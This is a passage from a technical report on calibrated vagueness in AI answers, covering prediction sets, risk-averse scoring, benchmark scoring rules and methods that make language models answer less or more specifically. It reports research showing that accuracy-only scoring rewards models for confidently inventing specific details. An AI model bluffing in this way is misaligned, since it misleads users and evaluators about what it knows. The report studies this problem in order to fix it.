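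A more accurate recogniser would not remove the problem if the limit still applied to the average error rate. Disputed videos resemble sufficient ones more than clearly insufficient videos do. Xiang and colleagues proved, for panels drawn at random from a larger pool of experts, that the rule that confirms the largest number of sufficient videos at a given average error rate also wrongly confirms the largest number of disputed ones. With a separate limit for disputed videos, better recognition does lead to more correct confirmations. The software needs information about which videos are disputed, but only during calibration, as with the species in the camera-trap example. Supporting a 10% limit with 90% certainty requires at least 22 disputed calibration videos.

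Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The 700 development videos included 205 sufficient and 135 disputed ones. At the test rates, protection would lose about 51 timely confirmations in a collection like this and avoid about 21 false confirmations of disputed videos, or roughly 2.5 lost for each false one avoided. This trade-off looks reasonable, because a lost confirmation makes the surgeon look again, while a false one could contribute to a lasting injury. The recogniser's quality is a larger obstacle, since about half of all confirmations in the test were of insufficient videos. The evidence for the protection is also thin, because with 2 errors in 39 videos, the true error rate could be as high as 15%.

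The software had only two outputs, and one of them, asking the surgeon to verify, is a form of abstention. An output between the two, such as one that names the criterion in doubt, might be more useful.

### Aversion to risk

People may prefer a coarser answer simply because they dislike risk. *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) studies how to score a classifier that answers with a set of classes. It starts from discounted accuracy, which scores a set of *k* classes as 1/*k* if it contains the true class and 0 otherwise.

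They derived this score from a betting game. The house accepts bets on single classes only, and pays 1 for a correct bet. A classifier that has narrowed the answer to *k* classes can bet on one of them at random. If the correct class is among them, the bet wins 1/*k* on average, however likely each class is. No other way of betting guarantees as much, so the house can pay 1/*k* for the set.

Under discounted accuracy, a coarser answer never has a higher expected score than the best specific one. A set's expected score is its total probability divided by its number of members, *k*. This is the average probability of its members, which cannot exceed the highest. In the running example, the expected scores are 0.40 for "Labrador", 0.35 for "Labrador or golden retriever" and 0.27 for "dog".

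Zaffalon and colleagues illustrate what is missing with two physicians. One always lists every possible disease, and the other names a single disease at random. Both have the same average score, but only the second physician's score varies from case to case. A risk-averse person dislikes such variation, so Zaffalon and colleagues pass the score through a utility function that reflects this dislike. They developed the method further in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (2012).

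For example, the function 2.2*x* − 1.2*x*² gives a correct single class a utility of 1, a correct pair 0.8 instead of 0.5, and a correct set of three 0.6 instead of 0.33. The expected utilities are 0.40 for "Labrador", 0.56 for the two retrievers and 0.48 for "dog". The pair is the best answer, but if the answer must be a single label, "dog" is best.

The advantage of caution shrinks as the number of predictions grows, because good and bad luck average out. A weakness of utility-discounted accuracy is that it depends only on the number of classes in the set, so a pair of edible mushrooms scores the same as a pair with one edible and one deadly species.

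### Informativeness as an end in itself

Some questions have no practical decision attached, and people still want answers that are both true and informative. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the philosopher Isaac Levi treated the choice of what to believe as a decision with these two goals. In the version that Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out, an answer is worth

probability − *q* × share of the possibilities it leaves open,

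where *q* is a person's boldness, from 0 to 1, and all possibilities count equally. Olsson's example is a liquid that will turn red, white or blue, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At a boldness of 0.3, "red" is worth 0.80 and "red or white" 0.79, so the person should conclude that it will be red. At 0.2 the values are 0.83 and 0.86, and "red or white" is better.

With *n* possibilities, this rule keeps each one whose probability is above *q*/*n* and rejects the rest. In the running example, the cut-off for the boldest person (*q* = 1) is 0.125. That leaves the two retrievers, so even this person would not answer "Labrador".

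Levi's earlier theory, which Carl Hempel had also developed, allowed only a complete answer or total suspension of judgment, much like selective classification. The 1967 version added partial suspension. Olsson objects to calling "red or white" an answer to the question of what colour the liquid will be. Someone who accepts it has made progress but still wants to know the colour, and may decide to run the experiment after all. Likewise, "dog" leaves the question open when a user has asked for the breed, so a system that gives a coarser answer should not present the question as settled.

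Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, apply the trade-off to everyday guessing. Latif has offers from four law schools, and past applicants with the same choice went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" is a natural guess and so is "Yale or Harvard", but "not Yale" sounds odd, although it has a probability of 62%. Dorst and Mandelkern propose that a guess is worth

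probability × *J*^(share of the options ruled out),

where *J* is at least 1 and measures how much the person values information. The best guess is all four schools when *J* is below 1.67, the top three up to 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" up to 10.25, and "Yale" above that. A wrong guess is worth nothing, however specific. In Levi's theory a wrong answer still gets credit for its detail, as in Goren and colleagues' measure of retained information.

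Under this formula, a good guess never includes one option while leaving out a more probable one. Dorst and Mandelkern hold that a guess is good or bad only relative to a question. In the running example, "dog" is a strange grouping if the question is which of the eight leaves the photograph shows, because it includes the husky, at 0.10, and leaves out the tabby, at 0.12. But "dog" is a complete answer, with a probability of 0.80, if the question is whether the photograph shows a dog, a cat or a vehicle. The question determines which distinctions matter, as the choice of action did for the mushroom.

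Skipper (2023) argues in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* that the formula violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and proposes another way to make the trade-off. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, do without a utility formula. Dorst and Mandelkern allow any value of *J* from 1 upwards, so their theory excludes odd guesses but does not determine how specific a guess should be, which has to come from the person who wants the answer.

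### When the purpose is unknown

A system often doesn't know why someone is asking. A person who uploads a photograph of a mushroom may want to eat it or just to know its name. The system can ask, or it can give an answer that people with different purposes can use.

Calibrated probabilities can serve users with different stakes. Kiyani and colleagues explain that anyone who wants the highest expected utility does best by acting as if calibrated probabilities were correct, whatever utilities they assign to the outcomes. A prediction set designed around one table of utilities lacks this flexibility, and they leave open whether a single prediction can serve many risk-averse users with different priorities. For the photograph of the dog, the system could reply "Labrador 40%, dog 80%, animal 95%", and each user could choose the level that suits them.

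Giving only probabilities is risky when one possibility is catastrophic, because some users will read only the top line. Suppose one in a hundred people who ask about the mushroom intends to eat it, and the system names only the edible species. If those people trust the answer, the average loss across everyone who asks is about 0.59 of a meal per question. A warning about the deadly species would prevent most of that loss, and everyone else would still learn the probable name. Giving only the genus would be worse for both groups, because it wouldn't warn the people who plan to eat the mushroom or tell the others which species it probably is.

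Where a system must have a default penalty for errors, λ, the people those errors would harm have the best claim to set it. A developer that gets blamed for mistakes but not for vagueness will tend to set λ too high, and one that sells impressive detail will tend to set it too low. In medicine, errors harm patients, who rarely choose the software, so a hospital or regulator should set λ on their behalf and publish it.

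### Detail that is dangerous

Sometimes a specific answer should be withheld because it is very likely correct and could help someone cause harm. OpenAI introduced safe completions with its GPT-5 model in August 2025. Earlier safety training taught models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. The new training is based on the answer instead, and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits. The model might then respond to a question about a dangerous pathogen with a general explanation of how it spreads and how to prevent infection, without laboratory instructions.

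A coarser answer given to prevent misuse can look just like one given out of doubt, but the harm it avoids comes from correct detail. Under the basic rule, the reward for a correct specific answer is negative if the reader would misuse it. Higher confidence then makes the specific answer worse, and a guarantee on the error rate does not prevent the harm. As models become more accurate, vague answers are needed less often because of doubt and more often to prevent misuse.

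A reader cannot tell from a vague answer alone whether the system is unsure of the details or is withholding them for safety, and may conclude that nobody knows them. When the reason is safety, there is usually little harm in saying so. A reader with a legitimate need then knows to ask a qualified source, whereas better evidence is needed if the system was unsure.

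## How should vaguer answers be scored?

"1961" is a true answer to the question "When was Barack Obama born?" Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, point out that ordinary question-answering tests still mark it wrong if the answer key lists "August 4, 1961", because they compare replies with answers at a single level of detail. A model that can reliably give only the year therefore has a better chance of scoring if it invents a day and month. Accepting every true reply creates the opposite problem. "The twentieth century" would score as well as the full date, and "a person" would be marked correct for most questions that begin with "who".

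### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models state falsehoods with confidence partly because of how tests are scored, since developers select and tune models by their test scores. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than "I don't know". Such bluffs tend to be specific, like "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

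One study of ten popular benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer with made-up details. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four benchmarks also give no reward for abstaining.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence target. As in Chow's rule, answering then pays only above a threshold, which here is *t* itself. For a target of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

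A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested this on four leading models of the time. In its consistency check, each model answered factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The check reduced errors but also accuracy, so ordinary scoring would discourage a developer from using it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the models scored higher with the check at every penalty. (With no penalty, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

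A model can use a stated penalty to decide whether to guess or stay silent, but the penalty doesn't determine how many points "1961" should get. If the grader marks it wrong, the model loses 3 points and would have done better to stay silent. If it is marked right, it gets as many points as the full date, so the model scores best by giving the vaguest answer the grader will accept. Kalai and colleagues want the model to give the most useful response in which it has enough confidence, but their scoring doesn't measure usefulness beyond right and wrong. They acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories.

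One recent benchmark does have a category for answers at the wrong level of detail. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 expert-level questions to 36 models and had another model grade the replies. If the correct figure is 24.8, the reply "25" is "partially correct". The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

so a partially correct answer counts for nothing, exactly like silence. Since a coarser answer earns 0 if true and loses a point if false, a model that wants a high score should never give one. A model that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth.

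*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses the same benchmark but counts partially correct answers as correct, so a rounded answer such as "25" earns a full point.

### Credit for each level

Yona and colleagues give each question a list of correct answers, ordered from fine to coarse. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. They call this setting GRANOLA, and it produces two scores. GRANOLA accuracy is 1 if the reply matches anything on the list and 0 otherwise, with "I don't know" left out of the average. Informativeness depends on the position *i* of the finest match:

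exp(−λ(*i* − 1)).

Here λ is the rate at which credit shrinks from one level to the next, whereas in earlier sections it was the penalty for an error. The first answer on the list scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0.

The list excludes most empty answers. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it without knowing who the question is about, such as "Earth" for a question about a birthplace. A language model wrote the coarser answers from short descriptions in Wikidata, a public database of facts. When the researchers checked the lists for 124 questions, every answer was correct, but about 6% had a problem of this kind, such as "a music label" for a question about a singer's label.

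A weakness of the formula is that it treats all steps as equal. Moving from Essex to England lowers the score as much as moving from "an American playwright" to "a playwright". The score also depends on how many levels the list happens to include.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, measure the size of each step instead. For dates, they assume that the reader starts out knowing only the right millennium. A correct answer earns

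log(1,000 years / years left open) / log(1,000 years / one day).

This is the leaf-count measure from the start of the report, with days as the leaves. A century scores 0.18, a decade 0.36, a year 0.54, a month 0.73 and a day 1. For places, the score depends on how many of the 1,092 cities in the data fit the answer. A typical continent scores 0.18, a country 0.51, a region 0.80 and a city 1. Any wrong answer scores −1, and giving no answer scores 0.

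Under this penalty, a full date is better than no answer if its probability of being right is above 0.50. The threshold is 0.65 for a year and 0.85 for a century. A year is better than a full date when it is at least 1.3 times as likely to be right. The scorer also has to choose how much to assume the reader already knows. For a reader who already knows the century, a correct year provides only 44% of the remaining information.

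Goren and colleagues needed a measure for text of any kind, which comes with no list of levels. They reuse the leaf-count formula, taking as leaves all the Wikidata entries of one type, such as people. A claim covers the entries it would be true of. Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 1 − log(20,313) / log(12,352,844), which is 0.39, and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" keeps about 70% of the claim's information. "Is a person" scores 0. The formula can compare unrelated claims, such as a birthplace and a profession, but Wikidata covers some countries and professions better than others. A rare fact also scores highly even if nobody wants to know it. Goren and colleagues measure errors separately, as the share of claims without supporting evidence.

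The simplest measure gives every coarser claim the same weight. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, split an answer into claims and give each supported claim 1 point if it keeps its original detail and 0.6 if it has been made coarser. A deleted claim earns 0, and an unsupported one loses a point. This method needs no database, but "the 1870s" and "the nineteenth century" would both earn 0.6 as coarser versions of the same date.

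### One answer, several scores

Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879. The table shows how each measure scores four replies to a question about his date of birth, if the GRANOLA list is "14 March 1879", "March 1879" and "1879".

| Measure | 14 March 1879 | 1879 | A wrong full date | I don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the full date | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRANOLA accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | left out |
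| GRANOLA informativeness | 1 | exp(−2λ) | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain with a penalty | 1 | 0.54 | −1 | 0 |
| Fixed weights with a penalty | 1 | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience, if "1879" is partially correct | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows give "1879" the same score if λ is 0.31, but with λ at 1, the year earns only 0.14. If the list left out "March 1879", the year would move up to second place and earn exp(−λ), or 0.73 when λ is 0.31, even though the answer would be no more informative.

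Scoring rules differ most in how they treat a wrong date. If a wrong date scores 0, a model loses nothing by guessing instead of staying silent, and it should fall back to the year only if the year is much more likely to be right than any full date. When answers are scored by information gain, the year must be at least 1.85 times as likely to be right if wrong answers carry no penalty, compared with 1.3 times if they do.

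### When the measure decides which system wins

Ellinger and Groh trained four open models to vary the detail of their answers. They scored each model before and after training under two rules, one that gives −1 for an error and one that gives 0. These are the results for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on dates of birth and death, multiplied by 100.

| Score for an error | Before training | After training |
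|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20.0 | 37.5 |
| 0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |

The trained version is clearly better by the first measure and slightly worse by the second. The difference between a version's two scores is its error rate, which training cut from 39% to 19.5%. If *k* is the penalty for an error, the versions score equally when 59.0 − 39.0*k* = 57.0 − 19.5*k*, which gives a *k* of about 0.10. The trained version is therefore the better choice if an error does more than about a tenth as much harm as a correct full date does good.

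That break-even penalty is more informative than either score. For questions about places, it is about 0.66 for a small Ministral model and above 4 for the largest model, Gemma 4 31B. With a penalty of 1, training therefore raises Ministral's score but lowers Gemma's. If tests published the error rate alongside the information score, readers could apply their own penalty.

The credit given for a coarser answer can also change which method ranks higher. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of editing the same long answers, which contained 11,705 claims. One deleted doubtful claims, and the other could also replace them with coarser versions, using cautious fixed thresholds. The second was more reliable, with support for 99.3% of the claims it kept, against 98.8% for the first. But it scored lower overall, 0.85 against 0.90, largely because it made about 2,100 claims coarser and each of these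 could earn at most 0.6. Based on their figures, the second method would score higher if a supported coarser claim earned more than about 0.88. The experiment doesn't show which value is right, since that depends on what the reader needs.

### Measuring detail without a reference answer

All of these measures need a list, a hierarchy, a database or a judgment about which version of a claim is coarser. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*, estimate the level of detail from the text alone:

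1. Extract the phrases that refer to something, such as "Tony Hawk" and "San Diego".
2. Convert each phrase into a point in a space learned from WordNet, where general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones further out.
3. Combine the distance from the centre with comparisons to 999 fixed reference points. A model trained on GRANOLA lists turns these into one number.
4. Rank that number against about 119,000 WordNet nouns, so that 0 is the finest and 100 the coarsest, and average over the phrases.

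Granuscore gives vaguer statements higher scores. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. Granuscore put two answers from the same GRANOLA list in the right order 89.0% of the time, and for answers to different questions it agreed with the lists 83.8% of the time. Looking up a phrase's depth in WordNet worked for only 18% of the answers, because most were not in WordNet.

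Granuscore does not measure truth, so a wrong city can score the same as the right one. It also cannot distinguish a vague answer from a refusal. Across four sets of questions, refusals averaged 72.5, correct answers 69.6 and wrong answers 66.0. The lower score for wrong answers fits the complaint that models guess at details, although the questions they got wrong also required more specific answers.

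### How far people agree

A score for detail is only as reliable as the human judgments it is based on, and people often disagree. Ellinger and Groh showed two annotators 200 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was more specific, regardless of whether either was true. The annotators could also mark the two as equal or not comparable, or mark one as a refusal. They made the same choice for 68% of the pairs, while chance alone would have produced about 29% agreement. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55.

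After discussing their disagreements, they judged 21 pairs, about one in ten, not comparable. No single scale of detail can rank such pairs. For example, "a Scottish writer" gives a nationality and "a thriller writer" gives a genre, so neither is coarser than the other.

Granuscore's agreement with the annotators' final labels was only κ = 0.26 on the 162 pairs they could compare. Counting words did better, at 0.38, although in the *Granuscore* tests it had ordered the short answers on GRANOLA lists no better than chance. The replies here were whole sentences, in which extra words often add detail. Combining the two measures gave 0.48, and using a language model as judge gave 0.57. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only two annotators and 200 pairs, but small differences in measured detail between two systems deserve little trust.

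### The generic answer as a baseline

Ranking answers avoids having to give them numerical scores. Ellinger and Groh tried a rule that ranks correct answers above refusals, refusals above errors, and more specific correct answers above vaguer ones. They then compared each model with a template that uses no facts about the subject. The template says that a book "was written by an author" when asked who wrote it, and that a person "was married to someone" when asked about a spouse.

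The template beat all four models more often than it lost to them, both before and after training. The trained Qwen model did best against it, winning 33% of the comparisons, losing 48% and tying 19%. This is partly because the rule ranks a true but uninformative answer above any error or refusal. A model wins more often than it loses only if it gives correct, more specific answers more often than it errs or refuses, and these questions were hard for models of this size.

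Ties, where the model was right but no more specific than the template, make up over a third of the trained Qwen model's correct answers. Training raised the model's accuracy by 33 percentage points, from 20% to 53%, but the share of answers that were both correct and more specific than the template rose by only 13 points. This difference would not show up if answers were scored only on whether they were true.

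A test can deal with the template by giving no credit for anything that follows from the question itself. Goren and colleagues' formula does this for claims that fit every item of a type, as "was written by an author" fits every book. An educated guess is harder to discount. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian. The answer may well be true, and a name is much less help in guessing the city. A test meant to measure what the model knows about that person has to require evidence as well as an answer.

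## How can a language model answer one question less specifically?

Unlike a classifier, a language model that answers in its own words has no fixed list of classes and often no label hierarchy. Dates and places have natural levels of detail (day, month, year; city, country, continent), but most answers do not. A model with low confidence about who wrote a poem could answer "a French author", "an eighteenth-century writer" or "a philosopher", and none of these categories contains another. The model itself must supply the possible answers, the broader descriptions and the confidence in each.

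Most methods estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. Language models generate words partly at random, so the answers can differ, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. If 16 of 20 answers give dates in 1879, the model's confidence in "1879" is about 0.8, even if no two answers name the same day. This calculation is the same as adding up leaf probabilities in a tree, but it uses counts instead of probabilities.

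### Stating what the samples share

Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT in December 2023 when Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. All of these are wrong, since the date is 1 December, but they all have the right year. Their method, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), recovers it in two steps:

1. Sample several answers at a temperature above zero.
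2. Give the answers to a language model, with the instruction to state what they have in common, or to say "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

For Bils, this produces "1958". Nobody has to define the levels in advance, because the second step finds a common description. More samples or a higher temperature make the answers more varied and the result coarser. Self-consistency, a simpler and older method, returns the most frequent answer, which doesn't help here because no date occurs twice.

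DRAG does not specify how many of the samples must agree. Taken literally, the instruction requires an answer consistent with all of them, so a single "1962" among twenty answers would change the result from "1958" to "the twentieth century". The aggregating model may ignore the outlier, but the user cannot control when it does.

Yona and colleagues tested DRAG on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, with 12,452 questions whose answer keys list several levels of detail. They report a gain of nearly 20 points in accuracy, which is how much DRAG's score rose when they accepted a true answer at any level instead of only the finest. Ordinary answers gained about 5 points from the same change. The 20 points therefore show how often DRAG gave a true but coarser answer, not how much more often it was right than the ordinary model.

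DRAG's gains were more modest in the direct comparison, where wrong answers from the medium-sized PaLM 2 fell from 50% to about 36%. Letting the model say "I don't know" reduced errors about as much, but the model then abstained on about 20% of questions, compared with 7% under DRAG. Correct coarser answers rose from 5% to 20% under DRAG. By subtraction, exact correct answers fell from about 45% to 37%, so DRAG also made some correct answers less specific. Leaving aside the benefit of fewer errors, this trade is worthwhile if a coarser answer is at least about half as valuable as an exact one.

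As the people and things in the questions became less well known, DRAG's accuracy on exact answers fell steeply, but its accuracy stayed almost flat when a correct answer at any level of specificity counted. Yona and colleagues conclude that the model had learned rougher facts about obscure subjects, although some of its rougher answers may have been guesses based on how a name sounds. PaLM 2 is several generations old, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

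### Describing a set of answers

DRAG does not let users choose an error rate. Jiang and colleagues add this control in Conformal Linguistic Calibration (CLC), which builds on their idea that a vaguer claim is true in more possible worlds. They arrange those worlds in nested sets, with each larger set including worlds further from the model's predictions, so the vaguest claims are false only if the real world is very different from those predictions.

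In practice, sampled answers stand in for the worlds:

1. Sample 100 answers to the question.
2. Have a language model list the distinct answers, treating "NYC" and "New York City" as one, and count the samples for each.
3. Start a set with the most frequent answer and keep adding the answers closest to it in meaning.
4. At each stage, have a language model write a sentence that fits every answer in the set and none of the sampled answers outside it.
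5. Use labelled questions to decide how many of the 100 samples the set must cover.

Suppose a model is asked several times which US city is the largest. It answers Los Angeles most often, and sometimes New York or Chicago. Replacing Los Angeles and New York with "a coastal city" gives a less specific answer that excludes Chicago. This answer is true because the largest city is New York, even though the model's most frequent answer was wrong.

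Step 3 differs from ordinary conformal prediction, which adds the most probable answers first. If a model's top answer for the year of Brexit is 2020, CLC adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent, because "2019 or 2020" is easier to describe in a phrase than "2016 or 2020". A label hierarchy also restricts which answers can be grouped, but in CLC a language model judges which answers are close for each question.

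In step 4, GPT-4o wrote the sentences, but it tended to leave out answers in the set that it could identify as false. Jiang and colleagues solved this by presenting the answers as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes. They checked 53 sentences by hand and found that 81% of the sampled answers that fitted a sentence belonged to the set it was meant to describe, and 91% of the answers in a set fitted its sentence. Since a vaguer sentence is not always strictly implied by the one before it, step 5 uses Learn then Test, which does not require nested answers.

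The experiments tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions that were hard for GPT-4, and Natural Questions, which contains questions people had typed into Google. Accuracy on both rose steadily as the sets covered more samples, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. When asked for the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the model first answered Kiev, which was wrong. The less specific answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but removing "central or eastern" made it true.

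On SimpleQA, the small model's accuracy was higher than GPT-4o's 38.2%. The comparison favors the small model because its score counts any true claim, however vague, and GPT-4o wrote the vaguer claims. The guarantees on SimpleQA were also weak. In an earlier version of the paper, the strictest limit Jiang and colleagues tested allowed 55% of the answers to be wrong. A set can cover at most all 100 samples, and if none is near the truth, a sentence describing them will usually be false too.

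CLC also did better than abstention, especially on SimpleQA, where the model was rarely sure of anything. Jiang and colleagues matched the two methods by percentage, so they compared a system that abstained on 60% of questions with one whose claims covered 60% of the samples. These percentages measure different losses, so the result does not establish which method leaves a reader better informed. A separate test showed that the added accuracy made claims less informative. It measured information by how surprising each claim was, given the question, and this fell smoothly as the claims covered more samples.

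Telling Llama to be vaguer did not work as well, because it tended to jump straight to "someone" or "something", whatever confidence the instruction asked for. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained it on 3,770 examples from the full procedure, so that it could rewrite a claim in one step to suit a requested confidence, from "guess" to "certain". The trained model left "The United States was founded on July 4th, 1776" unchanged at every level they show. For a Miguel Díaz born on 8 May 1994, it moved to "in the year 1994" and then to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which nobody could check or use. A fixed tree of dates would have given "the 1990s" as the step after the year.

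### Training a model to choose the level

Asking a question 20 or 100 times is expensive. Ellinger and Groh, in work from November 2026, do the sampling only during training, and the trained model then answers once. Their questions concern when and where 1,640 well-known people were born and died:

1. Ask the model each question 20 times.
2. Find the finest value that at least 16 of the answers support, such as a month, a year or a country.
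3. Rewrite the model's own answers so that they state this value and nothing finer. If no value has enough support, use "I don't know" instead.
4. Train the model on the rewritten answers.

The director David Lean died on 16 April 1991. Before training, Google's Gemma 4 31B answered "April 20, 1991". All 20 of its samples agreed on the month, and after training it answered "April 1991".

Whether the shared value is true plays no part in choosing it. Ellinger and Groh wanted the model to make better use of what it already knew, because earlier research suggests that training a model on new facts can make it invent more. The training examples therefore differ from model to model. Gemma's included 1,318 full dates and 105 cases of "I don't know", while those for LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest model, included 89 and 748. (A few dozen further examples for each model cover other subjects, such as who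 founded a company. There they used the finest correct answer that the model could pick out from 20 wrong ones.)

The agreement among samples was essential. When they trained LFM on its single ordinary answers, reworded in the same way, its scores fell slightly.

The table shows average scores under their information measure, multiplied by 100. A wrong answer counts as −100. "Prompt" means an instruction to give the finest reliable answer, and "best fixed level" means cutting every finer answer back to one level, such as the year.

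| Model | Questions | Untrained | Prompt | DRAG | Best fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Dates | −73.5 | −74.4 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| | Places | −34.1 | −33.5 | −34.7 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | −23.8 | −20.4 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| | Places | −12.0 | −25.2 | 16.6 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dates | 20.0 | 21.6 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| | Places | −19.3 | −17.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
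| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | −2.6 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| | Places | 19.2 | 33.0 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Training clearly helped the three smaller models. On dates, Qwen did about as well after training as with DRAG, which needs 20 samples per question. On places, DRAG did better than training for Ministral and Qwen, but it did little for LFM, which sometimes repeated parts of the instructions instead of combining the answers. The fixed level had an advantage because Ellinger and Groh chose it after seeing which level scored best on the test. Training still did clearly better than the fixed level for Ministral on dates and for LFM and Qwen on places.

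Gemma was different. Training improved its score for dates, but always stopping at the year improved it about twice as much. For places, a prompt was much the best method, and training may have done slight harm. (The differences between training and DRAG are too uncertain to rank the two for this model.)

Ellinger and Groh also asked questions of kinds left out of training, such as who owns a company or who wrote a book. Training raised Gemma's accuracy on these from 25% to 36%. But in 1,103 cases the untrained model gave the better response, and in 916 of those the trained model had replaced an abstention with an error. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the threshold of 16 out of 20 may lead a model to answer too readily, though they did not train with a stricter one. The shortage of abstentions in Gemma's training examples may have had the same effect. Only 105 of more than 4,300 were abstentions,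 because Gemma's answers about famous people are usually consistent.

These results do not establish that such training stops working as models grow, because the four models come from different developers and each had only one main training run. Still, some of Gemma's difficulties could carry over to stronger models. If a model rarely contradicts itself, this method has few chances to teach it caution. A stronger model may also need the training less, if it can already follow an instruction to answer only as precisely as it can. For places, that instruction raised Gemma's score by 14 points and lowered Ministral's by 13.

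### Training towards more detail

Models can also be vaguer than necessary. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) describe a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" with "the United States", although it has also learned the city and the hospital. They suspect that his name appears next to the country more often in the training text.

One method trains a model on questions whose correct answers are listed from fine to coarse. If the model gives a correct but coarse answer, the next training example is a finer answer from the list. If it gives a wrong answer, the next training example is "I don't know". In a second stage, the model learns to prefer answers with a higher reward, which is 1/√*j* for a correct answer at level *j* of the list, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

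The early stage never teaches a model to give a less specific answer. A model that gives Bils's birth date as 22 March 1958 would learn to say "I don't know", even though it had the year right. The reward in the second stage can correct this, because a correct year still earns 0.58 if it is third on the list.

The training raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct answers on Yona and colleagues' questions from 61% to 75%, and its informativeness score from 53 to 64. Training on the most specific answers alone gave 72% and 58. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the trained model was right on 70% of the questions it attempted, up from 54%. However, it attempted only about two thirds of them, and correct answers as a share of all questions fell from 54% to 47%, a loss that Cohen and colleagues describe as minor.

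They also examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes. The original model had been wrong on 84% of those questions. In another 13%, the new answer was much longer than the old one, and they suspect that the model had learned to treat length as a sign of information.

The right adjustment depends on whether a model's answers tend to be too specific or too coarse. PaLM 2 rarely gave coarse answers, so DRAG could help by making its answers less specific. A model that answers "the United States" when it could correctly name the city needs a push towards more detail. Ellinger and Groh's training could move a model in either direction, but only as far as its own samples agree.

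### Numeric ranges

For a number, the natural coarser answer is a range, which needs no hierarchy and can start and end anywhere. Suppose half of a model's answers are 1959 and half are 1960. With fixed levels, the model would have to name the century, because no single decade contains both years. The range "1959 to 1960" is far more informative. Ranges are also easy to test. If a model gives 90% ranges for many questions, about 90% of them should contain the true number.

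When language models are asked for a range that is very likely to contain the answer, their ranges contain it much less often than requested. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small commercial models of the time on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³), and scored them on the power of ten. When the models were asked for 99% certainty, their ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% certainty and 64% when it was asked for 99%.

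Their explanation is that a model uses only part of the range of answers its knowledge allows, and so leaves out the extremes. They proved that if this is true, and if the part it uses varies randomly between attempts, then asking repeatedly and combining the outer ends of the ranges would eventually give the right width.

Conformal prediction can correct the ranges without identifying why they are wrong. For each labelled question, it measures how far the true number lies outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if the number lies inside. It then sorts these distances and extends every new range at both ends by the distance at the usual conformal position. For example, extending a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹² by two powers of ten gives 10⁸ to 10¹⁴. With this correction, Epstein and colleagues brought the containment rate close to the requested level for every model. However,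 the extension is the same for every question, so ranges for easy questions become wider than necessary.

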